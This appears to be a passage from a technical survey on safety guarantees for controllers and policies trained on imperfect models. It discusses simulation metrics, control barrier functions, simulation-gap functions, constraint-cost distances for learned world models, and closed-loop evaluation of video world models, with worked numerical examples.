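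Both kinds of training usually average errors over recorded data, so they don't control errors at states that only a new policy would visit. Yu and colleagues point out that planners tend to choose actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, so lowering the average error doesn't prevent a serious failure at the chosen action. Collecting data under the new policy can expose such errors. A model trained by likelihood can use these data for any reward, whereas a model fitted to one value function may need retraining if the engineer later adds a safety cost that distinguishes dock A from dock B.

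## Distances tied to a safety specification

Value-based distances add up rewards over a whole run, so they can miss a brief violation of a safety limit. Even a constraint on the expected total safety cost allows occasional violations. Nonlinear gap metrics can bound signal peaks, but they count errors that move the plant away from danger as well as errors that move it closer. An engineer who knows the safety requirement can ignore model errors that cannot cause a violation, and so often needs a much smaller safety margin.

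### Tightening the requirement on the model

Under a *reach-avoid* requirement, a system must reach a target set while staying out of a forbidden set. For example, a drone must fly to a landing pad without hitting the furniture. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) studies how to guarantee that a plant with unknown dynamics meets such a requirement, using a controller designed on a model.

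The usual tool is the *standard simulation metric*. It compares the trajectories of the model and the plant when both start in the same state and run under the same controller. The metric is the largest distance between the two trajectories at any time, over all scenarios (starting states, targets and obstacles) and all controllers under consideration. If it equals d, the engineer enlarges every obstacle by d, shrinks the target by d, and designs a controller that meets this stricter requirement on the model. The plant's trajectory stays within d of the model's, so the plant meets the original requirement.

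P1 and P2 under the controller C = 0.2 show how needlessly strict this can be. Suppose the reference is a step of height between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 1.1. By direct calculation, the two outputs differ most, by 0.38, when the step height is 1. The standard metric therefore lowers the model's limit from 1.1 to 0.72, which permits references up to about 0.75. But P2 exceeds the 1.1 limit only for references above 0.93, because the largest difference occurs 0.04 seconds after the step, when P2 lags behind P1 and both outputs are well below the limit.

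The *specification-centric simulation metric* of Ghosh and colleagues considers only controllers that meet the requirement on the model, and counts only the runs in which the plant then violates it. For each of these runs, it records how close the model came to a violation:

d = max over counted runs of [ min over time of the model's distance to a violation ].

The distance to a violation is the smaller of the distances to the forbidden set and to the edge of the required set. Taking the minimum over time is enough because a run is ruled out if the model violates the stricter requirement at any moment. If no run counts toward d, d is zero.

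In our example, the counted runs are those with references above 0.93. At a reference of 0.93, P1's output rises to 0.89, which is 0.21 below the limit. For larger references the output comes closer to the limit, so d is 0.21. Lowering the model's limit to 0.89 excludes every reference that fails on P2 and permits all the others.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that no method that tightens the requirement by the same amount in every scenario can do better. With any smaller amount, some controller would pass on the model and fail on the plant. The proof assumes that tightening the requirement only removes controllers from consideration. Like the value-aware loss, the measure isn't a true metric, and it can change when the model and plant swap roles.

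### Results for a quadrotor and a car

The maximum over all scenarios and controllers is usually impossible to compute, so Ghosh and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw N scenarios at random, draw a controller for each that is safe on the model, run it on the plant and the model, and keep the largest distance. The number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1).

Then, with confidence 1 − β, a new random draw has a probability of at most ε of meeting the tightened requirement on the model but violating the original one on the plant. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, N is 2964.

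The table gives the estimates from their three examples. The "plant" in each is a computer simulation. For the quadrotor, the standard metric covers only controllers that are safe on the model, which makes the comparison fairer.

| Example | Room allowed by the requirement | Standard metric | Specification-centric metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state linear system | within 0.5 of the target | 0.43 | 0 |
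| Quadrotor, thrust too weak in the model | altitude from 0.5 to 2.5 m | 0.50 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, thrust too strong in the model | altitude from 0.5 to 2.5 m | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Car | within 0.5 m of the lane centre | not given | 0.34 |

In the first example, the model wrongly includes an effect of the input on a second state, and this effect moves the model away from the target. The plant always ends at least as close to the target as the model does, so no tightening is necessary. Using the standard metric would shrink the target's radius from 0.5 to 0.07.

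When the quadrotor model has too much thrust, a controller may need lift that the real machine can't produce. The specification-centric metric narrows the permitted band of altitudes from 2 metres to 1.8, and the standard metric narrows it to about 1. When the model has too little thrust, Ghosh and colleagues argue that every controller that is safe on the model is also safe on the real quadrotor, which is stronger. This is true if the controller reacts to the measured altitude and speed, but a thrust sequence fixed in advance could carry the real quadrotor into the ceiling.

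The quadrotor study also shows that a sampled maximum can be unreliable. The estimate of the standard metric was 0.30 over all controllers but 0.50 and 0.49 over the safe controllers alone, even though the true maximum over the full set cannot be smaller than the maximum over a subset. Ghosh and colleagues explain that controllers producing large distances can be rare in the full set, so random sampling seldom finds them.

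For the car, the model is a simple description of steering and speed, while the plant includes friction, a camera and software that detects the lane. A second car drives ahead and sometimes hides the lane markings. The controller failed to keep the car in its lane in 445 of the 2964 scenarios, or 15 percent. Ghosh and colleagues traced these failures to the lane-detection software. In one, the car started at an angle and the car ahead covered the rightmost marking, so the software mistook the left marking for the centre one. The metric thus included a sensor fault that an analysis of the car's dynamics alone would have left out.

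The resulting distance of 0.34 metres means the model must stay within 0.16 metres of the lane centre. The scenarios include starting positions up to 0.2 metres from the centre, so some of them already violate the tightened requirement.

The guarantee bounds the probability that a random draw both passes on the model and fails on the plant. If only a tenth of all draws pass the tightened requirement, as many as 10 percent of those that pass could still fail on the plant. The guarantee also applies only to controllers drawn in the same way as the samples. An engineer who searches for the fastest controller that passes may find one that random sampling would almost never produce.

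### Errors that point towards the boundary

A *control barrier function* h describes the safe states as those with h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the plant safe, the controller has to prevent h from falling too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive constant. This allows h to fall while it is large and stops it from falling when it reaches zero. A *safety filter* enforces the condition by taking the input that some other controller proposes and replacing it, when necessary, with the nearest input that satisfies the condition. The filter needs a model to predict dh/dt.

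Suppose the model's prediction of the state's rate of change is wrong by a vector d. By the chain rule, the prediction of dh/dt is then wrong by

δ = ∇h·d,

where ∇h is the gradient of h, which points in the direction in which h increases fastest. Only the component of d along the gradient has any effect on the condition.

For a robot beside a straight wall, h can be its distance from the wall in metres. If the robot drifts along the wall at 1 metre per second and the model doesn't predict this, δ is zero and the robot needs no extra margin. If it instead drifts towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second, the true dh/dt is 0.1 lower than predicted. The filter then guarantees only dh/dt ≥ −a·h − 0.1, so h can fall to −0.1/a. With a = 1 per second, the robot could end up 0.1 metres past the wall, so the engineer should move the boundary 0.1 metres into the room. If both drifts occur together,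 the error vector has a length of about 1.005, and a margin based on that length would be about ten times too large.

Increasing a to 5 per second reduces the required margin to 0.02 metres. But the filter then lets the robot approach the wall faster and brake later, which leaves less room for delays and weak brakes.

The projection can also mislead if h is a poor choice. For a car whose input is its acceleration, the state includes position and speed. If h is the distance to a wall, its gradient has no component in the speed direction, so an error in the predicted braking force gives δ = 0 even though it could cause a crash. This h is not a valid barrier function, because a car that reaches the wall at speed can't stop in time. A valid one must depend on speed, for example by requiring more distance at higher speeds, and the braking error then appears in δ.

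### Learning only the harmful component

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, use this projection to reduce what a model has to learn. They leave the model of the plant unchanged and train neural networks to predict δ, which they write as

δ = b(x) + a(x)·u.

Here a(x) is a learned function, not the constant above, and the second term allows for an error in how strongly the input acts. The test vehicle is a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing machine modeled with four states and one input. Learning the full error could require eight functions, two for each state, but learning δ requires only two.

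To collect training data, they record h during a run and differentiate it numerically. Each improved controller may take the Segway to states where the networks have no data, so they alternate between running the controller and retraining on all the data so far. In simulation, they changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15 percent without updating the controller's model to match. The original safety filter let h fall below zero twice. After ten training runs, the filter with the learned correction kept it above zero. On a real Segway, with a limit on how fast it could tip, three training runs were enough to prevent a violation that the original filter had allowed.

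These tests assume that a barrier function valid for the model is also valid for the plant. P1 and P3 show how this assumption can fail when their inputs are limited to ±1. If the output must not exceed 150, h = 150 − y is a valid barrier function for P1, because its controller can always bring the output down. But no controller can bring P3's output back once it passes 100, and correcting dh/dt doesn't change that.

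The tests also don't measure how much safety is lost when the learned correction is still slightly wrong. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) prove a bound on this loss in *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*. If the remaining projected error never exceeds δ̄ and the filter uses the constant a, the plant stays in the slightly larger set where h ≥ −δ̄/a. This is the margin from the robot example. An earlier theory, *input-to-state safety*, bounded the loss in terms of the whole error vector.

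In simulated and real experiments with the Segway, the learned correction reduced the largest projected error and so raised the lower bound on h. However, Taylor and colleagues measured that error along each trajectory after the run. A guarantee before the run requires a bound that holds at every state the plant might visit, and the paper leaves finding one from data to future work.

### Later work on uncertain barriers

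Some later methods do not need a known bound. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a reciprocal term that makes the barrier condition stricter as h approaches zero. This can offset any bounded disturbance if the actuator is strong enough. The paper also uses an estimate of the disturbance to make the controller less cautious, and tests the method in simulation, including on adaptive cruise control.

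Even with a perfect model, the filter can make mistakes if it doesn't know the plant's exact state. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) design a controller for noisy or estimated states that doesn't require knowing the size of the uncertainty in advance. Another limitation is that most robust methods need an explicit formula for the dynamics and for how the uncertainty affects h. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning to obtain a barrier that a controller can apply without such a formula.

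*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) also learns the model error, but does so during operation. A neural network, updated twice a second, learns the whole error vector d from recent flight data. Training compares predicted and observed states, so it avoids numerical differentiation, which amplifies measurement noise. Ten times a second, a statistical method called *conformal prediction* uses the network's recent mistakes to calculate a bound that should contain the current error with a chosen probability. A safety filter running a hundred times a second then guards against the worst error within that bound.

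The filter is cautious while the network is inaccurate and becomes less cautious as the bound shrinks. Pan and colleagues demonstrated it on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. Learning the whole vector takes more data than learning δ, but the engineer can later project the result onto a different barrier.

The stated probability in the conformal guarantee applies to one new prediction, but guaranteeing a safe flight requires the bound to hold throughout. Giving more weight to recent data, as Pan and colleagues do, helps when the wind changes but doesn't in general preserve the full stated probability. Their error term depends on the state and time but not directly on the input, so it is less suited than the earlier Segway method to a fault such as a weakening motor.

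### Simulation-gap functions

A bound on model error can also vary over the states and inputs without reference to any safety requirement. Let f(x,u) be the model's next state and f̂(x,u) the plant's. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, define a *simulation-gap function* γ, with one component for each state variable, such that

|f̂ᵢ(x,u) − fᵢ(x,u)| ≤ γᵢ(x,u)

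for every state and input in the permitted range. The engineer can then treat the plant as the model plus a disturbance no larger than γ and use existing methods to design a controller that works for every such disturbance. The plant in their studies is a detailed physics simulator, and they assume that it is close to reality.

To find γ, they choose sample states so that every permitted state is within distance r of at least one sample. They run the model and the simulator for one time step from each sample state with each input, then fit a function that is at least as large as every observed error and has the smallest possible maximum. Finally, they add L·r to cover the states between the samples, where L limits how fast the error and the fitted function can change with distance between states.

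They describe the result as a guarantee with 100 percent correctness, unlike probabilistic guarantees. But they estimate L from a finite number of samples, and an estimate that is too low invalidates the bound. The error may also jump, for instance when a wheel starts to slip or a robot touches an obstacle, and then no finite L exists.

In the first study, a pendulum must keep its angle between 0 and 0.2 radians and its speed below 0.5 radians per second. A controller designed on the model alone broke the angle limit in the simulator, while one that allowed for γ stayed within it, though from a smaller set of starting states. Sampling more densely tightened the bound; reducing r from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest gap in the angle from 0.0172 to 0.0048 radians per step.

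However, the published gap function doesn't support a guarantee for this controller. It allows an error of about 0.0076 radians in each 0.005-second time step, while the pendulum moves only 0.0025 radians in that time at the highest permitted speed. An error that always pointed outwards would push the pendulum past its limit within about 40 steps, whatever the controller did. Sangeerth and colleagues still report a region in which their controller is safe, so either they designed the controller with a different gap function or the design didn't allow for the full error.

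In the second study, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot must reach a target without hitting obstacles. It hit an obstacle when using the controller designed on the model alone, but reached the target when using the controller that allowed for γ. The published gap in position is about 0.063 metres per step, six times the distance the robot can travel in a step.

The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of state variables. Covering the Turtlebot's positions and headings at the stated r of 0.0087 takes at least 228 million sample states. With 441 inputs for each, that is at least 100 billion simulated steps, far more than seems possible in the reported 7.3 hours. The robot moves the same way everywhere on a flat floor, and using this fact would greatly reduce the number of steps, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

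In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, a later version of this work, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) replace the fitted formula with a neural network, because a badly chosen formula can make the bound needlessly large. They test it on the pendulum and on a robot whose wheels let it move sideways. As before, only the controllers that allowed for the gap met the requirements.

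For the robot, the largest values of the fitted network are 0.11 and 0.08 metres in the two directions. The allowance for unsampled states adds about 0.20 metres to each, mostly because the network may change steeply between samples. Each total is therefore about 0.3 metres, which is as far as the robot can travel in one step. A smoother network or denser samples would reduce the allowance, but the computation already took about a day and a half.

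### Data, controllers and changes of requirement

All of these measures need data from the plant, unless the engineer can justify a bound on the model's error another way. They differ in the kind of data they need and in how long the result remains useful.

| Measure | Data from the plant | Dependence on the controller | After a change of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard simulation metric | complete runs | covers the class of controllers sampled | still valid for the same controllers and starting states |
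| Specification-centric metric | complete runs, including failures | covers only controllers that are safe on the model | needs a new calculation and usually new runs |
| Learned error along the barrier gradient | states, inputs and h during runs | depends on the inputs the controller applies and the states it visits | needs new training for a new h |
| Simulation-gap function | single steps from samples of all states and inputs | none | still valid for the same states and inputs |

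The specification-centric metric gives the least tightening, but it is estimated from failures, which in the car study would have meant 445 real lane departures. It therefore suits a detailed simulator better than a road. A simulation-gap function needs no failures, but the engineer must be able to start the plant in any state, including states near or beyond the safety limit, which is also much easier in a simulator. The barrier method is the most practical on hardware because it uses data from ordinary runs, and a cautious controller can collect the first data.

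An engineer can combine a simulation-gap function with a barrier function to make the measurements reusable. Dividing the gap by the length of the time step gives an approximate bound eᵢ on the error in each state's rate of change. The projected error for any barrier function is then at most

|∂h/∂x₁|·e₁ + |∂h/∂x₂|·e₂ + …

Suppose the error bounds for the robot beside the wall are 1 m/s along the wall and 0.1 m/s towards it. Without a new experiment, the formula gives a projected error of 0.1 m/s for that wall and 1 m/s for another wall across the end of the room.

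## A constraint-relevant distance for learned world models

Training a policy inside a learned world model is fast and damages no equipment, because the runs are simulated. But the policy may also have to respect a safety limit, for example that a robot may fall in at most 5 percent of its runs. The optimizer checks this limit on the model, but it has to hold on the real robot. Value equivalence identifies the model errors that change an expected total, and barrier and simulation metrics identify those that bring a trajectory closer to a violation. An engineer would also like a single number, closer to the ν-gap, that gives the margin a policy needs on the model to be safe in reality. The simplest candidate serves here as an illustration and is not an established metric.

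### A margin on the safety budget

Suppose each step of a run has a safety cost, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The *constraint cost* J(π) is the expected total of these costs over a run of the real system under policy π, and Ĵ(π) is the total that the model predicts. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping J(π) at or below a limit d. If a run ends at the first fall, J(π) is the probability of a fall.

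Let Π be the class of policies that the optimizer may choose from, and let

D = max over π in Π of [J(π) − Ĵ(π)],

or zero if the model never underestimates the cost. Any policy in Π that satisfies

Ĵ(π) ≤ d − D

has a true cost of at most Ĵ(π) + D, and so meets the budget in reality.

Like b(G,C) > δν, the condition compares a margin computed on the model with a distance between model and plant. But D is one-sided, so it can change when the model and the real system swap roles. A model that exaggerates every danger has a distance of zero, although it may lead to a policy that hardly moves. D satisfies the triangle inequality, so an engineer can bound the distance from the model to the real system by adding the distance from the model to a detailed simulator and the distance from the simulator to the real system.

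The guarantee is also much shallower than Vinnicombe's theorem, which covers controllers that nobody has run on either plant. The theorem can cover them because a linear plant's frequency response and number of unstable poles determine its behaviour under every linear controller. A world model can be accurate at the states in its training data and wrong everywhere else, so D has to refer to the policies directly, and its guarantee follows almost immediately from its definition. D also has no known counterpart to the winding-number test, a quick check that would reject a model whose errors look small at each step but lead to a completely different outcome in closed loop.

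For a particular budget, D can be larger than necessary. The remedy that Ghosh and colleagues used for reach-avoid requirements works here too. It counts only the policies that break the limit in reality, and records how far below the limit the model puts them:

D(d) = max over π in Π with J(π) > d of [d − Ĵ(π)].

Every policy in Π with a predicted cost below d − D(d) meets the budget, and any smaller margin would admit some unsafe policy. When D(d) is positive, it is at most D.

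Both versions concern an average over runs, so they still allow occasional violations. Discounting the costs would also penalize later violations less, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall on the last of 100 steps would count 0.37 times as much as a fall on the first.

### A 5 percent limit over 100 steps

Suppose a delivery robot makes runs of 100 steps and falls with probability 0.002 on each step. A decorative lamp beside its track turns red or green on each step, like a fair coin, and has no effect on the robot. Model A has the right probabilities for the lamp but puts the probability of a fall at 0.0001 per step. Model B has the right probability of a fall but gives the lamp an 80 percent chance of turning red.

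| | Fall, per step | Fall, in 100 steps | Lamp turns red | KL divergence (nats per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 0.002 | 18.1% | 50% | 0 |
| Model A | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 50% | 0.004 |
| Model B | 0.002 | 18.1% | 80% | 0.223 |

After only 20 recorded steps, the likelihood ratio typically favours model A over model B by about 80 to 1. Model A also has the smaller L1 error, 0.0038 compared with 0.6 for B. But model A underestimates the risk of a fall during a run by 17 percentage points, while model B predicts it exactly. With a limit of 5 percent, an engineer who relied on model A would approve a policy that falls more than three times as often as allowed. The constraint-relevant distance is 0.171 for A and zero for B.

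As with the value-based losses, the conflict with likelihood appears when someone chooses between two finished models, or when a model lacks the capacity to fit everything. An event that happens once in 500 steps contributes very little to the average likelihood, so such a model can easily fit it poorly.

The policy class matters once the robot has a choice. Suppose it can also walk slowly, which never leads to a fall but earns less reward. A policy then sets the number of fast steps, from 0 to 100, and the true limit of 5 percent allows 25. The table gives D for model A when the class is limited to policies with at most the stated number of fast steps.

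| Most fast steps in the class | D for model A | Highest predicted risk that qualifies | Policies that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.6 points | 0.37% | all |
| 30 | 5.5 points | none | none |
| 100 | 17.1 points | none | none |

Adding five fast steps to the class removes the guarantee, because D then exceeds the whole budget. The budget-specific distance D(d) still gives one. It is 4.74 points for the full class, so a policy qualifies if its predicted risk is below 0.26 percent, and exactly the policies with at most 25 fast steps do. This works because model A ranks the policies correctly and its only error is in the scale of the risk. But finding the 0.26 percent threshold requires the real failure rates, and an engineer who had them could correct the model instead.

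### Why the distance is hard to estimate

Optimization favours policies for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, even when the model is right on average. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies all fall in 10 percent of real runs, and the model's predictions scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 2 points. About six candidates will have a predicted rate below 5 percent, and the lowest predicted rate will be about 3.5 percent. If the limit is 5 percent, the optimizer will choose one of these six, although none of them meets the limit in real runs.

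Yu and colleagues define the *exploitability gap* for this effect as the reward the model predicts for the policy optimized on it, minus the reward the policy earns in reality. Of roughly forty works whose models are meant to support decisions, they found essentially none that reported this gap. For constraints, the gap would be J(π) − Ĵ(π), where π is the optimized policy. Since this policy is in Π, its gap is a lower bound on D. A large gap is a reason to reject the model, but a small one gives little evidence about the next policy trained on it.

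Rare failures also need a great deal of data. At 0.002 per step, 500 recorded steps contain no fall with a probability of 37 percent, and maximum likelihood would then put the probability of a fall at zero. Testing is expensive for the same reason:

- To show with 95 percent confidence that one fixed policy falls in at most 5 percent of runs, an engineer needs 59 runs without a fall.
- A policy that falls in 3 percent of runs is good enough, but it would pass this test only 17 percent of the time, so a fair test has to be longer and allow some falls.
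- For a limit of 0.1 percent, the number of runs without a fall rises to 2,995.
- Checking 1,000 policies against the 5 percent limit with 95 percent confidence overall would take 194 runs each, or 194,000 in total.

If Π contains every possible policy, D is usually useless. Suppose the training data contains no stairs and the model treats them as level floor. A policy that walks onto the stairs then has a predicted risk near 0 and a true risk near 1, so D is close to 1 and uses up any useful risk budget. A designer can restrict Π to policies that stay near the recorded data, but this may exclude the improvements training was meant to find.

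Like the ν-gap, D would be useful mainly before the design is finished, because an engineer who already has a policy can test it directly without considering the rest of the class.

A recent result gives some insight into where the gap comes from. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, split the difference between real and imagined cost into two model biases. One is the bias in the predicted cost of the current step. The other is the bias in predicting, one step ahead, the cost of the rest of the run. For a system whose state the policy can observe fully, the identity is

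J(π) − Ĵ(π) = Σ over steps of E[(c − ĉ) + (E_P[V̂(s′)] − E_P̂[V̂(s′)])],

where c and ĉ are the true and predicted costs of the step, V̂ is the cost that the model predicts for the rest of the run, and P and P̂ are the real and modelled transition probabilities. The outer average runs over the states that the real system visits under π.

For model A with 100 fast steps, the bias in the immediate cost contributes 17.2 points. The bias in the remaining cost subtracts 0.1, because the model predicts that more runs will continue and could therefore fall later. The identity is exact, but an engineer can't evaluate it from old data if the new policy visits new states. Shmueli and Shperberg conclude that a safety margin based on model error would need error bounds that engineers can't usefully estimate from training data. This is a serious objection to using D in practice, but it doesn't affect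 D's definition or the guarantee.

### Stating what the model is for

D is undefined until someone specifies the policies, the run length and the cost. Yu and colleagues propose in a June 2026 paper that developers state such choices before anyone evaluates a world model. In their *decision contract*, developers specify the task family, policy class, action interface, horizon and decision use the model is meant for. The use might be planning, safety testing or ranking existing policies. A fuller version of the contract also lists the variables that matter for the task, such as contacts and safety conditions, and states whether the model outputs estimates of its own uncertainty.

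For the delivery robot, a contract could specify that the model is for choosing the number of fast steps in 100-step runs on one track, and that a fall is the safety event. Model A fails this contract and model B passes it. If the contract instead covered predicting the track's appearance for a film, the results would reverse.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing with four sets of policies: those that produced the training data, fixed reference policies of varying strength, policies that lead to unfamiliar states, and policies optimized on the model. For optimized policies, their protocol includes the rate of constraint violations. The protocol would supply much of the data needed for a lower bound on D.

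The contract doesn't specify how accurate the model must be. Yu and colleagues give example thresholds for tabletop robots, such as an average calibration error of at most 0.15 for predicted success and correct ranking of at least 75 percent of policy pairs. They intend these to be adapted to each domain. An error of 0.15 is three times the robot's whole safety budget, so a model could pass comfortably and still be useless for checking the constraint. A safety contract would also need to state the budget and the largest acceptable underestimate of the cost.

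*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) surveys 163 works and follows errors through six stages, from data collection to model updates after deployment. It defines an error as *decision-critical* if it changes at least one safety-relevant result of planning, such as which plans are acceptable, how the safest plans rank or which action the planner selects. Model A's error is decision-critical at a limit of 5 percent because it makes the policy with 100 fast steps acceptable. The lamp error in model B changes none of these results.

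The test has only two outcomes, so a designer can't use it to work out how much margin would make model A safe to use. Its outcome also depends on the planner and the plans the planner considers. But the test is easier to apply than D, because it needs only the decisions that arise.

Wang and colleagues also separate four levels of evidence: the model's accuracy, its effect on planning, the system's behaviour when it runs, and the system's safety over a long deployment. They place the comparison of predicted and realized constraint violations at the planning level, and warn that success at one level doesn't imply success at the next. For example, a planner may predict no violations because the model omits the event that would cause them.

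### Learning under a constraint in imagination

Several research groups already train policies in world models with a safety cost separate from the reward. Most weight this cost by a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, so the policy maximizes reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm raises λ when the cost exceeds a set limit and lowers it otherwise. To adjust λ, it can measure the cost either in the model or in reality.

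For model A, it matters a lot whether the algorithm sets the penalty for falling from imagined runs or real ones. In imagined runs, the risk of falling is at most 1 percent, well under the limit, so the algorithm lowers the penalty to zero. The policy then takes 100 fast steps and falls in 18 percent of real runs. If the algorithm uses real runs instead, it raises the penalty until the policy falls in about 5 percent of them, which corresponds to about 25 fast steps.

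SafeDreamer, which adds cost prediction to the Dreamer family of world models, uses the imagined cost when it trains a policy in imagination. CA-MAMBA, Shmueli and Shperberg's method for teams of agents, uses the measured cost. After each real episode, it changes the Lagrange multiplier by a small constant times the difference between that episode's cost and the budget. Each agent still uses the model's imagined runs to learn which actions lead to more cost. CA-MAMBA rescales these cost estimates to a standard spread before applying the multiplier, so multiplying all of the model's costs by the same factor has no effect. It would therefore be largely immune to model A's kind of error.

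However, a penalty can't make up for every model error. If the model treats the staircase as level floor, it predicts no extra constraint violations there, so raising the penalty will not steer the policy away. The method also measures the true violations by letting them happen, which is acceptable in a computer game but may not be with a heavy robot.

Shmueli and Shperberg test CA-MAMBA on battles in the game StarCraft, where the cost is the loss of the team's own units, and on simulated robots that must stay below a speed limit. They compare it with two methods that learn without a world model, giving all three the same number of interactions. In StarCraft, CA-MAMBA has a lower cost than both in 23 of 24 combinations of task and cost limit, and a higher win rate in 22. On the robots, all three methods end within the limit, and CA-MAMBA earns 2.8 to 12 times as much reward.

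The limit is harder to meet in StarCraft. CA-MAMBA meets only 5 of the 12 nonzero limits, and no method meets a limit of zero losses. The model's cost estimates don't seem to be the main obstacle. When Shmueli and Shperberg fixed the weight on cost to equal the weight on reward, the agents' losses on one StarCraft task were less than half those of a team that ignored cost, and the agents won more often. With five times this weight on cost, they avoided combat and won no battles. These controlled tests cover one task per benchmark, so they only suggest that the rule for setting the weight needs more work than the model does.

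*SafeDojo* (2026) applies constrained learning to robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. A video world model generates the consequences of the robot's actions, one network scores progress on the task, and another predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. Each group of four tasks has 1,500 simulated training runs, half of them with collisions. On the easier level of a simulated benchmark with obstacles, the method raises the share of runs that succeed without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative. On a harder level that it didn't train on, it is only competitive with the best method that uses no world model. It also has the best average results on five tasks with a real robot arm, using no unsafe data from that arm.

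SafeDojo's budget applies to predicted contact probabilities, not the collision rate. The average of the 16 highest probabilities in a run must stay below 0.2, so a run with one certain collision and no other risk would satisfy the budget with a score of 1/16, or about 0.06. The penalty weight is also adjusted using the imagined cost. The measured collisions therefore show that the policies became safer than the alternatives, but meeting the budget in the model doesn't imply any particular collision rate in reality.

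Requiring a larger margin can also make learning harder. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), SafeDreamer has very few violations but earns much less reward, and it fails to learn some tasks. In the same comparison, a method without a world model did worse on both reward and safety when trained with a cost limit of 2 than with a limit of 25. If an engineer computes a large D and tightens the budget to match, training may therefore no longer produce a useful policy.

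Short imagined runs are another source of error. *PIGDreamer* (2025) trains a policy in imagination with cost prediction, but each imagined run lasts 15 steps, and a separately learned estimate supplies the cost beyond that point. For the delivery robot, this estimate would have to account for most of the risk in a 100-step run.

### Comparing world models in closed loop

Other researchers test world models by observing what happens when a robot uses them. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) recommends such closed-loop tests because they expose errors that accumulate as the agent acts on the model's predictions.

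*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) places different image and video models in the same planning loop. A base policy proposes several plans, the world model generates the view each plan would lead to, and a scoring step chooses the plan to carry out. The agent then observes the result and plans again. The four simulated tasks are recognizing a partly hidden object (551 episodes), finding the place where a photograph was taken (144), exploring a building to answer a question (184) and moving objects with a robot arm (200). The table gives success rates for three of the tasks, with a large vision-language model as the base policy.

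| | Recognition | Navigation | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy without a world model | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| Wan2.1 video model, unmodified | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1 after training on actions and their results | 62.6% | 45.1% | not given |
| SVD, a much smaller video model, after the same training | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |

Visual quality was a poor guide to task success. *Controllability* mattered more. Zhang and colleagues measure it by how closely the predicted view resembles the view that the action produces. After training on actions, SVD does better on all three tasks than the unmodified Wan2.1, which has about nine times as many parameters. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly reports that the commercial video models with the best visual scores show limited improvement on measures specific to robots.

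The gain on the robot arm is only two percentage points, or four episodes out of 200, which could easily be chance. This task also involves the most physical contact, so it is the closest to many safety constraints. World-in-World's main results give success rates, answer scores and path lengths but no rate of collisions or other violations, so a planner could do well on all of these measures while colliding with furniture.

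In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team uses a world model to evaluate existing policies. The team fine-tunes the video model Veo 2 to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot would show for a given sequence of movements. It then tests eight policies on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the video model and on real robots. Each simulated run lasts 8 seconds, and people judge whether it succeeded. The study uses more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests with altered scenes.

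The simulator ranks the eight policies accurately but underestimates their success rates. In another test, the team adds unfamiliar objects or backgrounds to the scene and uses the simulator to predict how much each kind of change harms one policy. The predicted and real success rates have a correlation of 0.86, and the *mean maximum rank violation* is 0.06. For each case, this measure takes the largest real difference in success rate between that case and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all cases.

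Correlation and ranking are useful for picking the best of several policies, but they can't verify that a policy stays within a budget. Over the 101 policies with different numbers of fast steps, Model A's predicted risks have a correlation of more than 0.999 with the true ones, and it ranks every pair correctly, but it still underestimates the risk by a factor of about 18 to 20.

In *ProWorld* (2026), predicted and real success rates have a correlation of 0.95 over 12 pairs of policy and task. Adding recordings of failures to the training data raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.93, but it changed the line fitted through the results more. On that line, the predicted success rate for a policy that never succeeds in reality fell from 18 percent to 11 percent. Errors of this kind matter for a constraint because the model overestimates the worst policies. The Veo simulator underestimates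 success rates, but an engineer can't assume that other world models will too, and a model that does may still underestimate accident rates.

The Veo study examines safety through examples. The team generates scenes that contain a hazard and looks for dangerous behaviour in the predicted video. The simulated robot touches a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closes a laptop with scissors on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The team reproduced both behaviours on a real robot with props. This is a good way to find failures without endangering anyone, but it doesn't provide a violation rate. The team also reports that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate and that objects sometimes appear from nowhere.

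| Work | Main comparison | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| World-in-World | task success when planning with different models | no rate in the main results |
| Veo simulator | predicted and real success of fixed policies | examples of unsafe behaviour, no rate |
| SafeDojo | task success and safe success of trained policies | collisions, in simulation and on a real arm |
| CA-MAMBA | reward and cost of trained policies | lost units and speed violations, in simulated benchmarks |

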